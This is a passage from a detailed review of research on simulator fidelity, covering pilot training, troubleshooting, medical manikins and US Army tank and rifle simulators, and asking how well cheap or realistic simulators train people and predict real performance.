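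Regulators also have reason to be more cautious than flying schools. Studies by Trans World Airlines and American Airlines in 1969 indicated that experienced pilots could qualify on a new type of aircraft with all their training in a simulator. A pilot trained this way may carry passengers on early flights in the real aircraft, so there is little opportunity to make up for a cue the simulator lacked. Simulators are also the only safe place to practise many emergencies, where disturbance motion should matter most. If nobody knows whether motion is necessary, it is safer to require it.

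Bürki-Cohen and Go, of the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, argued in *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* (2005) that the cues a regulator requires should be both necessary and sufficient for full transfer of training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then turning its simulator guidelines into binding regulations. A simulator with every possible cue may well be sufficient, but airlines may not need to pay for all of them.

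Researchers have since tried cheaper ways of giving pilots motion cues. Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go (2010), in *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator*, compared a full flight simulator with a training device that provided motion cues only through a dynamic seat. They recorded the pilots' control inputs, as Matheny had advised, and how precisely they flew. However, the recordings came from a simulator, so they cannot show what the pilots would have done in the air.

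### Finding faults

Troubleshooting requires a technician to decide what to test first and what each result implies. In *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals*, Doozandeh and Hedayati (2022) combined 25 studies of troubleshooting training, published between 1964 and 2015, with 1,481 participants in total. The equipment included radars, aircraft engines, chemical plants and a toilet cistern. They counted each training condition as a separate experiment, which gave them 57 experiments. They rated each simulator's fidelity as low for an abstract diagram, high for features such as video, realistic 3-D graphics or physical components, and medium for anything in between. They also rated transfer, using "high" only for large improvements on the target task.

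| Fidelity of the simulator | Experiments | Low transfer | Medium transfer | High transfer | Share with high transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Medium | 27 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 48% |
| High | 22 | 1 | 4 | 17 | 77% |

Realism seems to have helped overall, and the relationship was statistically significant (*p* = 0.039). But Doozandeh and Hedayati concluded that no level of fidelity was best in every case. The relationship was significant only for people who already had substantial training when they divided the experiments by skill, and only for electronic systems, not mechanical ones, when they divided them by equipment. They recommend medium fidelity for teaching beginners to troubleshoot electronic systems, partly because it costs less.

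The evidence for a difference by skill level is weaker than it looks. The highly skilled group consists of eight experiments from three papers, with five from a single paper on aircraft engines. Beginners also did better with more realism. Their transfer was high for 1 of 4 low-fidelity simulators, 7 of 14 medium-fidelity ones and 10 of 14 high-fidelity ones, which is close to the pattern for all trainees. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two groups differ.

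Ten studies reported enough data for Doozandeh and Hedayati to calculate the benefit of higher fidelity in standard deviations. High fidelity outperformed medium fidelity by 1.51, but the results showed signs that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. A standard correction for this reduced the advantage to 0.39, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to 1.34. Doozandeh and Hedayati call the decrease slight, although it removed about three-quarters of the effect. High fidelity outperformed low fidelity by 2.82, but that estimate comes from only three comparisons.

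The design of some experiments also favoured realism. In one by Allen, Hays and Buffardi (1986), some people learned to find faults on a circuit built from physical parts, and others learned from a symbolic drawing of it. Those who had used the physical circuit later found faults faster, but they were tested on the same kind of circuit they had practised on. According to Doozandeh, the researchers suggested that the others needed time to apply what they had learned from the drawing to the physical parts. The delay with Dougherty's photographic mock-up did not last, and a longer test might have shown whether this one did.

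Fidelity can also benefit teamwork. Briggs and Johnston (1966), in *Stimulus and response fidelity in team training*, trained two-man teams to intercept aircraft by radar. Teams did better on the final task, which was also a simulation, if they had trained with displays faithful to it, and also if they had practised responses faithful to it.

### The instructor's contribution

Williges and colleagues describe a crude trainer from the University of Illinois that gave students a view outside the cockpit. Flexman, Matheny and Brown (1950) found that it helped people training for a private licence, but Ornstein, Nichols and Flexman (1954) found the same device ineffective with military pilots. The explanation offered was that the value of the view depended on the teaching that went with it.

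Few studies control for how trainees are taught. Noble points out that Povenmire and Roscoe documented no standard lesson plans for the trainer, so the savings they reported may partly reflect how well each instructor used it. Even the field trial with the missile panel compared soldiers taught indoors from a drawing with soldiers taught outdoors, where two instructors said it was harder to hold the men's attention. This may be one reason why decades of research have produced little firm advice. Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw unambiguous conclusions about how best to use such devices.

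### From training results to test scores

In the missile-panel study, every soldier took his test on the working replica, whatever he had trained on. The study therefore does not show that a 75-dollar drawing would also work for testing.

A test on the drawing would also omit a large part of the job, because 36 of the 92 steps consist of watching for a light, listening for a sound or reading a meter. The soldiers could still learn the sequence when the instructor announced these signals in training, but announcing them in a test would give away what the candidate is supposed to notice. The score would measure how well candidates remember the order of the steps, so someone who misses warning lights could get full marks.

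Cox and colleagues also tested 16 soldiers, all trained on the real panel, on both the real panel and the working replica. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.80, though with only 16 men the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.93. This is still better evidence about the replica as a test than any of the comparisons between training groups, because it shows whether the same men did well on both panels. They did not run a similar trial with the drawing, which would have required another 16 men.

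Comparing group averages cannot replace such a trial, because averages can match even when individuals rank differently. In the first experiments, each training group's lowest score was between 53 and 72, and its highest was 90 or more. Examiners need to predict these differences between individuals, which training experiments treat as noise because they make the device's effect harder to see.

Neal and colleagues describe a study by Taylor, Talleur and colleagues (2004) of instrument proficiency checks, which test whether a pilot can still fly safely by instruments alone. The study divided 75 pilots into three groups of 25. One group took a first check on a personal-computer trainer, another in a more elaborate training device and the third in an aircraft. All then took a second check in the aircraft. The groups did not differ significantly, but this does not show that the personal computer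 is an adequate substitute, because pilots' performance on the first check did not predict their performance on the second. However, with so few pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation, and performance on single flights may be too unreliable to correlate strongly in any case.

The two airline studies of 1969 were more encouraging. According to Williges and colleagues, simulator evaluations accurately predicted performance in the corresponding aircraft. By 1972 airlines were giving nearly all their pilots' check rides in simulators.

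Noble argues that tests need more fidelity for more skilled candidates. Experts use all the sights, sounds and movements of the cockpit, so a test that leaves some of them out may not let experts show what they can do. Novices can find the same detail overwhelming. This is plausible, but much of the evidence he offers comes from studies of learning. To test the idea, researchers would have to give novices and experts both a plain and a realistic test, then see which better predicted each group's later flying.

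## Training experiments in medicine

Medical schools and hospitals also buy simulators mainly for teaching, and the most realistic ones can cost nearly six figures. Many studies have found that students learn a lot from such devices, but Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, pointed out that most of these studies compared the simulator with no training at all. That comparison shows that practice helps, but not that the expensive features do, because students with a cheap model might have learned just as much.

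The apparent benefit of high-fidelity simulation depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Educational efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in neonatal resuscitation training* pooled three trials that compared it with traditional training, and the simulator groups scored 1.63 standard deviations higher in skill. *Digital Health Professions Education in the Field of Pediatrics* pooled five trials, on newborns and older children, that compared realistic manikins with simpler ones, and the advantage was 0.62 standard deviations. The trials also differed in other ways, so the contrast is only rough.

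Norman and colleagues found 24 studies that compared high- with low-fidelity simulation and measured performance. The studies covered auscultation (listening to the heart and lungs), surgical technique, and the management of complex situations such as cardiac arrest. Both kinds of simulation consistently led to better performance than no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for high fidelity over low, and the average differences were only 1 to 2 per cent.

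### Heart sounds, kidney stones and breathing tubes

Harvey is a cardiology manikin on which students practise examining the heart. *Relative effectiveness of high‐ versus low‐fidelity simulation in learning heart sounds* (De Giovanni, Roberts and Norman, 2009) compared it with a CD. Thirty-seven third-year medical students at the University of Leeds shared an hour of teaching. One group then spent three hours learning with Harvey, and the other spent the same time with the CD. Six weeks later, both groups examined real patients with stable heart sounds, and the testing was blind.

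| Average score with real patients | Trained on Harvey | Trained on the CD |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying heart sounds | 3.11 | 2.47 |
| Diagnosis | 2.94 | 2.84 |
| Communication skills | 18.9 | 19.6 |
| Examination skills | 17.4 | 17.5 |

The Harvey group scored about a quarter higher at identifying heart sounds, but the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The group had almost no advantage in diagnosis.

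In *The effect of bench model fidelity on endourological skills*, Matsumoto, Hamstra and colleagues (2002) taught 40 final-year medical students to remove a stone from the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. The surgeon passes a thin telescope up the ureter and catches the stone in a small wire basket. One group had only a teaching session. The other two practised under experienced surgeons, one group on a model that cost 20 Canadian dollars to make and the other on a model that cost 3,700 to buy. Examiners who did not know which group each student was in tested everyone before and after the training. The students who practised on the cheaper model did significantly better than those who had only been taught, and there was no significant difference between the two models. The final test was presumably also on a model, since Matsumoto and colleagues mention no patients and students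 would not be allowed to try this procedure on a patient after a single practice session.

*Fiberoptic oral intubation* (Chandra, 2008) tested respiratory therapists on real patients, in whom they had to place a breathing tube in the windpipe by steering a flexible scope through the mouth. Fourteen therapists first practised on a virtual-reality simulator, and another fourteen practised on a model that did not look like an airway but was designed to refine their handling of the scope. Each therapist then intubated two healthy, anaesthetised patients, and examiners who did not know which group the therapist was in scored each attempt. The groups did not differ significantly in ratings, checklist scores, time or success. Everyone improved from the first patient to the second, so they learned something from a single real attempt that they had not learned from the simulators.

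Chandra's comparison involved more than the devices, because experts guided the therapists who used the simple model. Good coaching may have made up for the poorer device, as it did for the soldiers who learned from a drawing of a missile panel. The study also selected patients who looked easy to intubate, and a difference might appear only with a difficult airway.

*Does Fidelity of Simulation Equipment Matter in Fiber-Optic Airway Training?* (Lacy, 2023) summarises a more recent trial of the same skill, in which 24 anaesthesia residents at one centre each performed 20 intubations in training. Those who used the expensive high-fidelity model reached competence faster than those who used the low-fidelity one. This is compatible with Chandra's result, since two groups can end up equally good after different amounts of practice.

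### Where realistic manikins do better

The best evidence for realism comes from courses on resuscitation. Cheng, Lockey and colleagues (2015), in *The use of high-fidelity manikins for advanced life support training*, reviewed 14 studies and found that people trained on realistic manikins performed 0.59 standard deviations better at the end of the course. There was no significant benefit for knowledge, or for skill at any later time up to a year.

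The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which reviews the evidence behind resuscitation guidelines, has since updated this work. The update, *Manikin physical realism for resuscitation education* (Donoghue, Allan and colleagues, 2025), included 21 studies published up to April 2024, 19 of them randomised trials. Fourteen were already in the earlier review, so the two reviews' results are not independent.

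| Outcome | Randomised trials | Result for the more realistic manikins |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in a simulated emergency, end of course | 8 | Better by 0.66 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.25) |
| Written knowledge, end of course | 7 | No significant difference (0.24; −0.23 to 0.71) |
| Time to critical tasks, end of course | 3 | Faster in two |
| Teamwork, end of course | 3 | Better in one, better in one of three scenarios in another, no difference in the third |
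| Skill after three months or more | 3 | Better in one |
| Written knowledge after three months or more | 3 | Better in two |
| Learners' preference or confidence | 10 | Higher in seven |
| Care of real patients | 0 | – |

With an advantage of 0.66, a randomly chosen person from the high-fidelity group would outscore one from the other group about 68 per cent of the time. At the ends of the interval, the figures would be 52 and 81 per cent. It is therefore fairly clear that the average favours the high-fidelity group, but uncertain by how much.

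The average also combines very different results. The review's table shows that six of the eight trials individually found no significant difference in skill. One of the six, by Conlon, may have found one, because another group of researchers describes its high-fidelity trainees as significantly better in practical performance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.8. If so, the simpler manikin would give better results in roughly one setting in five. Donoghue and colleagues rated the certainty of all the evidence as low or very low, partly because every trial had at least some risk of bias and because trainees always know which manikin they are using.

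*Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training* found a similar gain in skill, 0.63, and also a gain in knowledge of 0.38. But it pooled comparisons with simpler simulation and with traditional training. The gain in knowledge at the end of the course was larger, 0.51, when the comparison was with traditional training alone, so part of the overall gain probably comes from simulation of any kind.

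Trials have produced conflicting results on whether the gain in skill lasts. Lo and colleagues trained 86 American medical students in advanced cardiac life support. The high-fidelity group scored 83 per cent at the end of the course and the other group 70 per cent, but a year later there was no significant difference. Aqel and Ahmad taught basic life support to 90 nursing students in Jordan and found that the gap widened. The high-fidelity group led by 1.6 points on a skills checklist at the end of the course and by 2.5 points three months later, because the other group forgot more. Settles and colleagues found no lasting difference among 146 health professionals. The review's table also lists a trial by Nimbalkar and colleagues, with about 100 Indian medical students, that found no difference either at the end of the course or at three months. The evidence leans towards a gain that fades,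 but four trials with different courses and follow-up times are not enough to establish this.

A better score on one measure doesn't always mean better care. In a trial by McCoy and colleagues, medical students trained on the more realistic manikin pressed the chest to an average depth of 4.6 centimetres, compared with 3.9 for those trained on the less realistic one. Both averages were below the guideline minimum of 5. The first group also averaged 123 compressions a minute, slightly above the recommended maximum of 120, while the second averaged 116.

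In 2020 the committee recommended that centres use the more realistic manikins if they have the money, space and trained staff to use them well. The case for these manikins is weaker in poorer settings. Donoghue and colleagues cite a review of medical training in low- and middle-income countries, in which Issa and colleagues found no significant benefit from greater realism and recommended the simpler models.

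### Confidence without better performance

Learners usually like realistic simulators, but this could become a problem if it leads them to overrate their abilities. Massoth, Röder and colleagues investigated this with 135 fourth-year medical students in Münster in *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence* (2019). They randomly assigned 67 students to a session with an advanced manikin in a mock intensive care unit and 68 to a session with the same teaching content but a standard manikin in an ordinary ward room. The students then managed a simulated cardiac arrest in groups of four, and two investigators scored their performance from video.

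The group that trained on a high-fidelity manikin and the group that trained on a simpler one both got about 4.5 more questions right on a 20-question test after the course than before it. Their final averages were 16.5 and 16, respectively. The range for the true difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from 0.3 questions in favour of the simpler manikin to 1.3 in favour of the high-fidelity one, so the extra realism can have improved knowledge only slightly, if at all.

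On the videos, the groups did about equally well on most items, but the low-fidelity group did significantly better on four. On one of these, 42 per cent of that group kept up chest compressions while the defibrillator charged, against 21 per cent of the high-fidelity group. These four results need some caution because the investigators scored about 25 items, of which about one would reach significance by chance, and because students who work in fours influence each other's scores. The raters also knew which group they were watching, though if they shared the common belief that realistic manikins are better, their bias would have favoured the high-fidelity group.

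The students who trained with high-fidelity equipment rated themselves more highly. After the course, 41 per cent of them thought they could handle a resuscitation better than the low-fidelity group, whose performance they had never seen. Massoth and colleagues conclude that high-fidelity simulation causes overconfidence, which they worry could harm patients because other research links overconfidence to diagnostic errors.

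Their data do not quite support the first part of this conclusion. Before the course began, 69 per cent of the high-fidelity group already believed that they had a learning advantage. This belief came from knowing that they would get the better manikin, and training on it did not strengthen the belief, since the share fell to 53 per cent afterwards. To find out whether realism itself inflates confidence, researchers would have to train students on an advanced manikin without telling them that others had a simpler one, and then compare each student's self-rating with the student's score.

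The trial does show that learners' opinions are poor evidence about which simulator to buy. After the course, 88 per cent of the high-fidelity group considered high-fidelity simulation the superior method. In the low-fidelity group, which used a simpler manikin, the share who thought so fell from 69 per cent before the course to 38 per cent after it.

### How much the null results prove

Several trials with null results were too small to rule out a useful advantage for realism. The table gives the smallest true advantage that each trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting, assuming a simple comparison of two groups of equal size.

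| Trial | Learners in the two groups | Tested on | Smallest advantage it would probably detect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Giovanni and colleagues | 37 | Real patients | 0.95 |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | About 27 | Probably a model | 1.1 |
| Chandra | 28 | Real patients | 1.1 |
| Massoth and colleagues | 135 | Simulated emergency | 0.5 |

If realistic training gave a true advantage of 0.6 standard deviations, roughly what the resuscitation reviews report, Chandra's trial would have missed it about two times in three. The heart-sound trial may have found such an advantage. Its *p*-value of 0.06 with 37 students corresponds to about 0.64 standard deviations, with an interval from just below zero to 1.3. That estimate is almost exactly the pooled result for resuscitation skill, but reviewers who count significant results would record the heart-sound trial as a failure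 for high fidelity and the resuscitation result as a success.

Small samples cannot fully explain the non-significant results, however. If high-fidelity training had a substantial benefit that individual trials were too small to detect, averaging the results of many trials would reveal it. Norman and colleagues found average differences of 1 to 2 per cent, far smaller than the 13 points in Lo's trial. This is better evidence against a large general benefit than any number of non-significant results. It does not exclude a large benefit for some tasks, because the average combines results for heart sounds, surgery and resuscitation.

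A second weakness is that researchers often measure the outcome on another simulator, and the choice of simulator can determine the result. De Giovanni and colleagues first ran a pilot study in which ten students took tests on both Harvey and the CD.

| Group | Correct when tested on Harvey | Correct when tested on the CD |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Harvey | 72% | 36% |
| Trained on the CD | 60% | 60% |

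Students trained on Harvey scored 12 points higher than the CD group when tested on Harvey but 24 points lower when tested on the CD, so a study using only one of these tests would have favoured the training that matched it. Ten students are too few to trust the exact figures, but those trained on Harvey seem to have learned partly to recognise Harvey's own sounds. One possible reason is that high-fidelity simulators typically present each condition with little variety, as *Evaluating the impact of high- and low-fidelity instruction*, a trial with nursing students, notes. In Brunswik's terms, even a very lifelike manikin can be an unrepresentative sample of hearts.

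The resuscitation trials have the same weakness as the quasi-transfer experiments on pilots, because they all measured skill in simulated emergencies. The meta-analysis of newborn resuscitation describes one high-quality study that also tested people in real care, where the improvement seen in the simulator may not have carried over. The two trials above that used real patients found no significant advantage for realism, though both were small.

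The cheap devices in these trials also had more in common with the real task than the label "low-fidelity" suggests. The CD let students hear heart sounds, which is most of what they needed to learn to recognise them. Chandra's model required the same movements of the scope as a real airway. Matsumoto (2007) writes in *Low-Fidelity Ureteroscopy Models* that a model can succeed without looking realistic, provided that trainees can practise the relevant steps with the same skills. These trials therefore support replacing an expensive replica with a cheap model that keeps the demands of the task, but not with one that removes them. Hamstra and colleagues made the same distinction when they proposed dropping the word "fidelity".

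This distinction may also explain why realism helped more in resuscitation training. Most of the trials that Donoghue and colleagues reviewed compared an advanced manikin with a static one. A pulse that can disappear makes a manikin more lifelike, but it also gives the trainee information that calls for a decision. With a static manikin, someone else has to announce the change, so the trainee never practises noticing it. The standard manikin in Münster simulated breathing and vital signs, and the advanced one brought no benefit there. To test this explanation, researchers could compare a manikin that looks real but does nothing with a plain one whose pulse and breathing change. If the explanation is right, trainees should learn more from the plain one.

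Crabtree, Chandra and colleagues (2008), in *Fibreoptic airway training*, found that the time people took on a simulator task was a poor indicator of how well they intubated real patients, so an examiner could not rely on it to identify which trainees would do best with patients.

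## Simulator scores and live-fire results in the army

Researchers can directly test whether simulator scores predict performance on real equipment by studying tank crews. US Army tank crews fire live ammunition on a qualification course, usually once a year. Researchers can score the crews in a simulator shortly beforehand, then correlate those scores with the live-fire results.

Whether simulator scores predict live-fire results matters most to the Army National Guard, whose part-time crews have little training time and limited access to firing ranges. If commanders could trust the scores, they could use a simulator at a local armoury to identify weak crews and give them more practice before they used any ammunition.

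In the National Guard studies, the qualification course, Tank Table VIII, consists of ten engagements, six by day and four by night. A crew scores up to 100 points on each for speed and accuracy, minus penalties for procedural mistakes, and needs 700 points out of 1,000 to qualify. The main simulator is the Conduct-of-Fire Trainer, which reproduces the commander's and gunner's stations of an M1 tank, including the sights, fire controls and lighting. The commander and gunner follow their normal procedures and shoot at computer-generated targets. A mobile version travels between armouries on a truck.

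### Short tests and longer ones

*Predicting Table VIII Tank Gunnery Performance From M-COFT Hit Rate and Demographic Variables* (Smith and Hagman, 1992) cites a review of four early studies of this trainer. Three found no significant correlation between simulator and live-fire scores, and the fourth found a few low correlations for speed but none for accuracy. Some of these studies compared a single simulator exercise with a single live-fire exercise. Campshure and Drucker found the first clear relationship in 1990, when they instead used how far crews had advanced through the simulator's training programme.

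Smith and Hagman therefore gave 24 National Guard crews a broader test. It took about an hour and had four exercises, including one at night and one from a moving tank in fog. Crews received standard instructions and no feedback or coaching. The score, called hit rate, was roughly the number of hits per second, so it depended on both speed and accuracy. It correlated 0.65 with the crews' later totals on Table VIII.

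No single exercise did nearly as well. The best correlated 0.42 with the live-fire total, and the other three 0.27, 0.21 and 0.20. Combinations of two exercises averaged 0.37, and combinations of three averaged 0.42. Smith and Hagman point out that if they had used only the fourth exercise, they would have concluded that simulator and live-fire performance were unrelated.

The correlation of 0.65 is probably too high. With 24 crews, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.33 to 0.83, and a rough calculation suggests it is in the lower half of that range. If four exercises each correlate 0.28 with live fire and not at all with one another, their sum correlates 0.55 with live fire, and any overlap between the exercises lowers this figure. The calculation is rough because hit rate is not a plain sum.

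The live firing was also unusual. The crews were the first to use a new, electronically scored range, and they did badly, averaging 356 points, with only one crew qualifying. They scored nothing in 44 per cent of engagements, mostly because they did not find the target in time to fire.

Crews whose commander reported perfect eyesight averaged 476 points on the range, while other crews averaged 289. Yet commanders' eyesight did not correlate significantly with simulator scores. Spotting a distant real target may depend more on eyesight than spotting a computer-generated one does. If so, a more realistic display would improve the test. The finding is tentative because it rests on 21 commanders' descriptions of their own eyesight, and eyesight was one of many characteristics that Smith and Hagman examined.

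### Applying the prediction to new crews

A commander needs a prediction that works for crews other than those who supplied the data. In *Predicting Table VIII Tank Gunnery Performance From M-COFT Hit Rate*, Smith and Hagman (1994) gave the same test to 49 new crews the day before they fired Table VIII. Their commanders had averaged 68 hours on the simulator and their gunners 43, compared with two hours for the first sample. The new crews averaged 563 points on the range, and seven qualified.

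| Simulator exercise | Correlation with live fire, 24 crews (1992) | Correlation with live fire, 49 crews (1994) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: daylight, own tank stationary | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 2: fog, own tank moving | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 3: night | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 4: auxiliary sight | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| All four combined | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The combined test again did better than any single exercise, though only slightly better than the best one. The best exercise in the second study had been one of the weaker ones in the first, so an examiner who had kept only the best exercise from the first study would have chosen the wrong one.

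Smith and Hagman then used the 1992 data to set two pass marks for the simulator, 2.3 and 2.9 hits a minute. Crews at the lower mark should average 700 points on the range, and 85 per cent of crews at the higher mark should score at least 700.

| Pass mark | Crews predicted to qualify | How many of them did | Crews predicted to fail | How many of them qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 hits a minute | 16 | 4 | 33 | 3 |
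| 2.9 hits a minute | 7 | 3 | 42 | 4 |

Of the crews above the higher mark, 43 per cent qualified, though 85 per cent had been expected to. Smith and Hagman concluded that the predictions were better than chance but of little practical value.

The simulator had ranked the new crews moderately well, but the old equation did not accurately predict live-fire scores from their simulator scores. One more hit a minute in the simulator was associated with about 280 more live-fire points in the first sample, but only about 110 in the second. One reason for the error is that hardly any of the first crews had scored near 700, so the pass marks depended on extrapolating beyond the data. Based on the second sample's figures, 85 per cent confidence would require 4.4 hits a minute, which none of the 49 crews achieved.

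When Smith and Hagman pooled all 73 crews, the correlation was 0.67, higher than in either sample alone. They attribute the increase to the wider range of scores. Correlations are weaker when the members of a sample are similar. For example, height predicts success at basketball less well among professional players than among the general public.

But the second sample averaged higher than the first on both measures, which alone would produce a positive correlation in the pooled data, even if the simulator could not distinguish between crews in the same sample. Removing the difference between the samples, using the published averages and spreads, lowers the correlation to about 0.53. A commander comparing crews in one battalion should expect a correlation near this lower figure. The higher figure applies to a mixture of barely trained and well-trained crews, provided the samples differed because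 of their gunnery and not the new range.

### Test scores and progress in training

The National Guard also had a simulator for the full crew, called GUARDFIST I. In *Predicting Table VIII Tank Gunnery Scores From a Test of GUARDFIST I Proficiency*, Smith and Hagman (1993) gave 19 Idaho crews a 75-minute, 30-target test on the simulator, and the crews fired Table VIII the next day. The correlation between the two scores was −0.26, which does not differ significantly from zero. The true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.22, but it is unlikely to be as high as the 0.53 found with the other trainer.

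Smith and Hagman suggest that the test may still have been too narrow. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the test took longer than the successful one on the other trainer and also included night firing, moving targets and an auxiliary sight. Similarity among the crews doesn't explain the result either, since their live-fire scores ranged from 383 to 921.

Eight of these crews had trained on GUARDFIST I over three weekends the previous autumn. Crews had to complete each task before moving on to the next, and they completed between 40 and 89 tasks. The number of tasks a crew completed correlated 0.86 with its Table VIII score six months later, but with only eight crews, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.39 to 0.97. Training time was not significantly related to live-fire scores.

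Smith and Hagman warn that this does not show that the training worked. Motivation may have led some crews both to apply themselves in the simulator and to do well later on the range, while less motivated crews did poorly at both. They add that progress in the simulator would still help a commander tell strong crews from weak ones.

If motivation is the explanation, a crew's progress over several weekends has a kind of psychological fidelity that a single test lacks, because it reflects how hard the crew works over time. But progress might be a weaker sign of a crew's usual effort if it were used to decide whether the crew could go on to live firing, because even an unmotivated crew would then have a reason to push through the tasks.

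### Recoil and noise

A later study, Smith and Hagman's *Using the Laser Marksmanship Training System to Predict Rifle Marksmanship Qualification* (2003), compared a plain rifle simulator with a more realistic one. On an indoor range, 186 part-time soldiers fired lasers from the barrels of real rifles at small pop-up targets. One group had to cock the rifle by hand after every shot. The other fired blanks that reproduced nearly all the recoil of live ammunition and half the noise. Both groups fired the Army's standard 40-target course with live rounds within 24 hours, and needed 23 hits to qualify.

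| | Laser only | Laser with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 110 | 76 |
| Weapon | M16A2 rifle | M4 carbine |
| Correlation with live-fire score | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average hits in the simulator | 28.1 | 29.9 |
| Average hits with live ammunition | 27.2 | 24.2 |
| Share reaching 23 hits in the simulator | 81% | 86% |
| Share reaching 23 hits with live ammunition | 86% | 68% |

Recoil and noise did not significantly improve the prediction, and Smith and Hagman recommend the cheaper laser-only version. The study is too small to show that realism adds nothing. By a rough calculation, the true difference between the two correlations is somewhere between 0.17 in favour of the laser-only version and 0.27 in favour of the realistic one. The groups also came from different units in different states and used different weapons.

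The realistic version, which used blanks, overstated live performance by almost six hits, while average scores on the plain version, which used only the laser, were close to the live averages. A score of 28 on the plain version therefore corresponded to an 80 per cent chance of qualifying, but with the same score on the realistic version the chance was only slightly better than even.

About half the soldiers fired the live course first, so these were not strictly predictions. To check their equations, Smith and Hagman derived them from a random half of each group and applied them to the other half, and the correlations held up. But both halves came from the same unit, so this check could not show whether the equations would work for other units. The tank equation had already failed when they applied it to crews from other units.

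### When live fire fails to predict live fire

An earlier study found that crews' accuracy in live-fire practice did not predict their accuracy in qualification. Kress (1981), in *Validation of Tank Gunnery Training Tasks*, followed 54 crews from one battalion in Germany through two live-fire practice courses and then Table VIII, the qualification course. The courses had similar targets and similar average hit rates, at 57 and 64 per cent in practice and 56 per cent in qualification. But correlations between crews' accuracy on the practice courses and on the daytime part of Table VIII ranged from −0.25 to 0.23, and none was significant.

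Kress suggests several reasons. The courses used different ranges and arrangements of targets, and the Army ran the practice courses less strictly than the qualification. Each crew also fired at few targets (twelve for the main gun on the first daytime practice course and eight on the second), so luck could easily change its ranking.

The best predictor was a miniature range, where crews fired a .22-calibre rifle mounted on the tank's gun at targets one-sixtieth of full size. First-round hits on this range correlated 0.33 with first-round hits on Table VIII, the qualification course, and the times crews took to open fire correlated 0.38. In another exercise, crews fired a laser at full-size panels up to 1,900 metres away. This exercise looked much more like Table VIII, but hit scores on the two correlated only 0.13.

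The laser exercise was also easier, so this comparison isn't a fair test of scale. It had no moving targets, and crews hit 87 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent on the miniature range, which left less room for good crews to stand out. Kress also calculated 126 correlations between training tasks and Table VIII. Nineteen were significant, but chance alone would produce about six, so some of the nineteen are probably flukes.

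### Realism against number of tasks

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how much random error weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(test reliability × criterion reliability)

The true correlation is the one researchers would find if neither measure contained random error. The formula assumes that errors in the test are unrelated to errors in the criterion.

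Smith and Hagman's 1992 data allow a rough estimate of the reliability of Table VIII scores. Crews' totals on the odd-numbered engagements correlated 0.43 with their totals on the even-numbered ones, which implies a reliability of about 0.60 for all ten. With that reliability, even a perfect test would be expected to correlate only √0.60, or 0.78, with scores from one run of the course. A correlation of 0.53 looks stronger compared with that limit than with 1, although the reliability estimate is uncertain because it is based on 24 crews.

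The formula also shows how a less realistic test can predict better. Suppose an examiner has one afternoon and can run either a few elaborate scenarios or many plain exercises.

| | Realistic, short test | Plainer, long test |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation with the criterion | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Reliability of the test | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Observed correlation, perfectly reliable criterion | 0.51 | 0.62 |
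| Observed correlation, criterion reliability of 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The realistic test measures something closer to the job, but it predicts less well because so much of each score is luck. An unreliable criterion lowers both tests' correlations with it by the same proportion, so it does not change which test predicts better.

More testing time could reverse the result. Making a test *k* times as long with similar tasks raises its reliability from *r* to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In this example, the realistic test would match the plain one at about 2.2 times its length. An examiner who has time for that many realistic scenarios should use them.

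*Validating Measures of Performance* (1999), by Michael Kane, Terence Crooks and Allan Cohen, discusses the trade-off between how realistic a test's tasks are and how many it can include. After scoring a performance, an examiner generalises from the tasks in the test to similar tasks, and then extrapolates from those to the job. Realistic tasks make the extrapolation safer, but they usually take longer, so the test contains fewer of them and the generalisation is weaker.

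The tank studies fit this account, though luck was probably not the main problem with the short tests. In an earlier study by Graham, crews who repeated a simulator test of 15 to 20 minutes got fairly consistent scores, with a reliability of at least 0.70 on six of nine measures. But when Smith and Hagman compared different exercises in 1992, crews' scores on the same measure hardly correlated from one exercise to another. Crews evidently differed in what they were good at, much as Groeger and Murphy's drivers did. A longer test therefore helps mainly if it covers more of the job, and repeating the same daylight exercise four times would probably add little.

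### Whether the qualification course represents combat

All these studies use live fire as the measure of real performance, but the Army wants to know how crews would fight in combat. Table VIII is itself a test that samples a tank crew's job. It uses the real tank and real ammunition, but in the course that Kress studied, the targets were wooden panels that did not return fire. A controller normally stopped engagements after 40 seconds, and crews hardly manoeuvred at night, for safety.

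Kress also had doubts about the course because none of the separate tests of the tank commander's skills, such as finding the range to a target or correcting the gunner's aim, predicted results on Table VIII. Those tests may have been poor, but Kress thought the course might not require some critical gunnery tasks, especially from the commander. The report recommended that the Army review whether the objectives of Table VIII were valid indicators of combat performance.

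In some respects, the simulator may be closer to combat than the range is. One exercise in Smith and Hagman's tank test showed other vehicles firing and included a friendly tank, and the scoring adjusted for hits on friendly targets. If Table VIII scores do not reflect the judgement this exercise requires, their correlation with simulator scores understates the simulator's usefulness.

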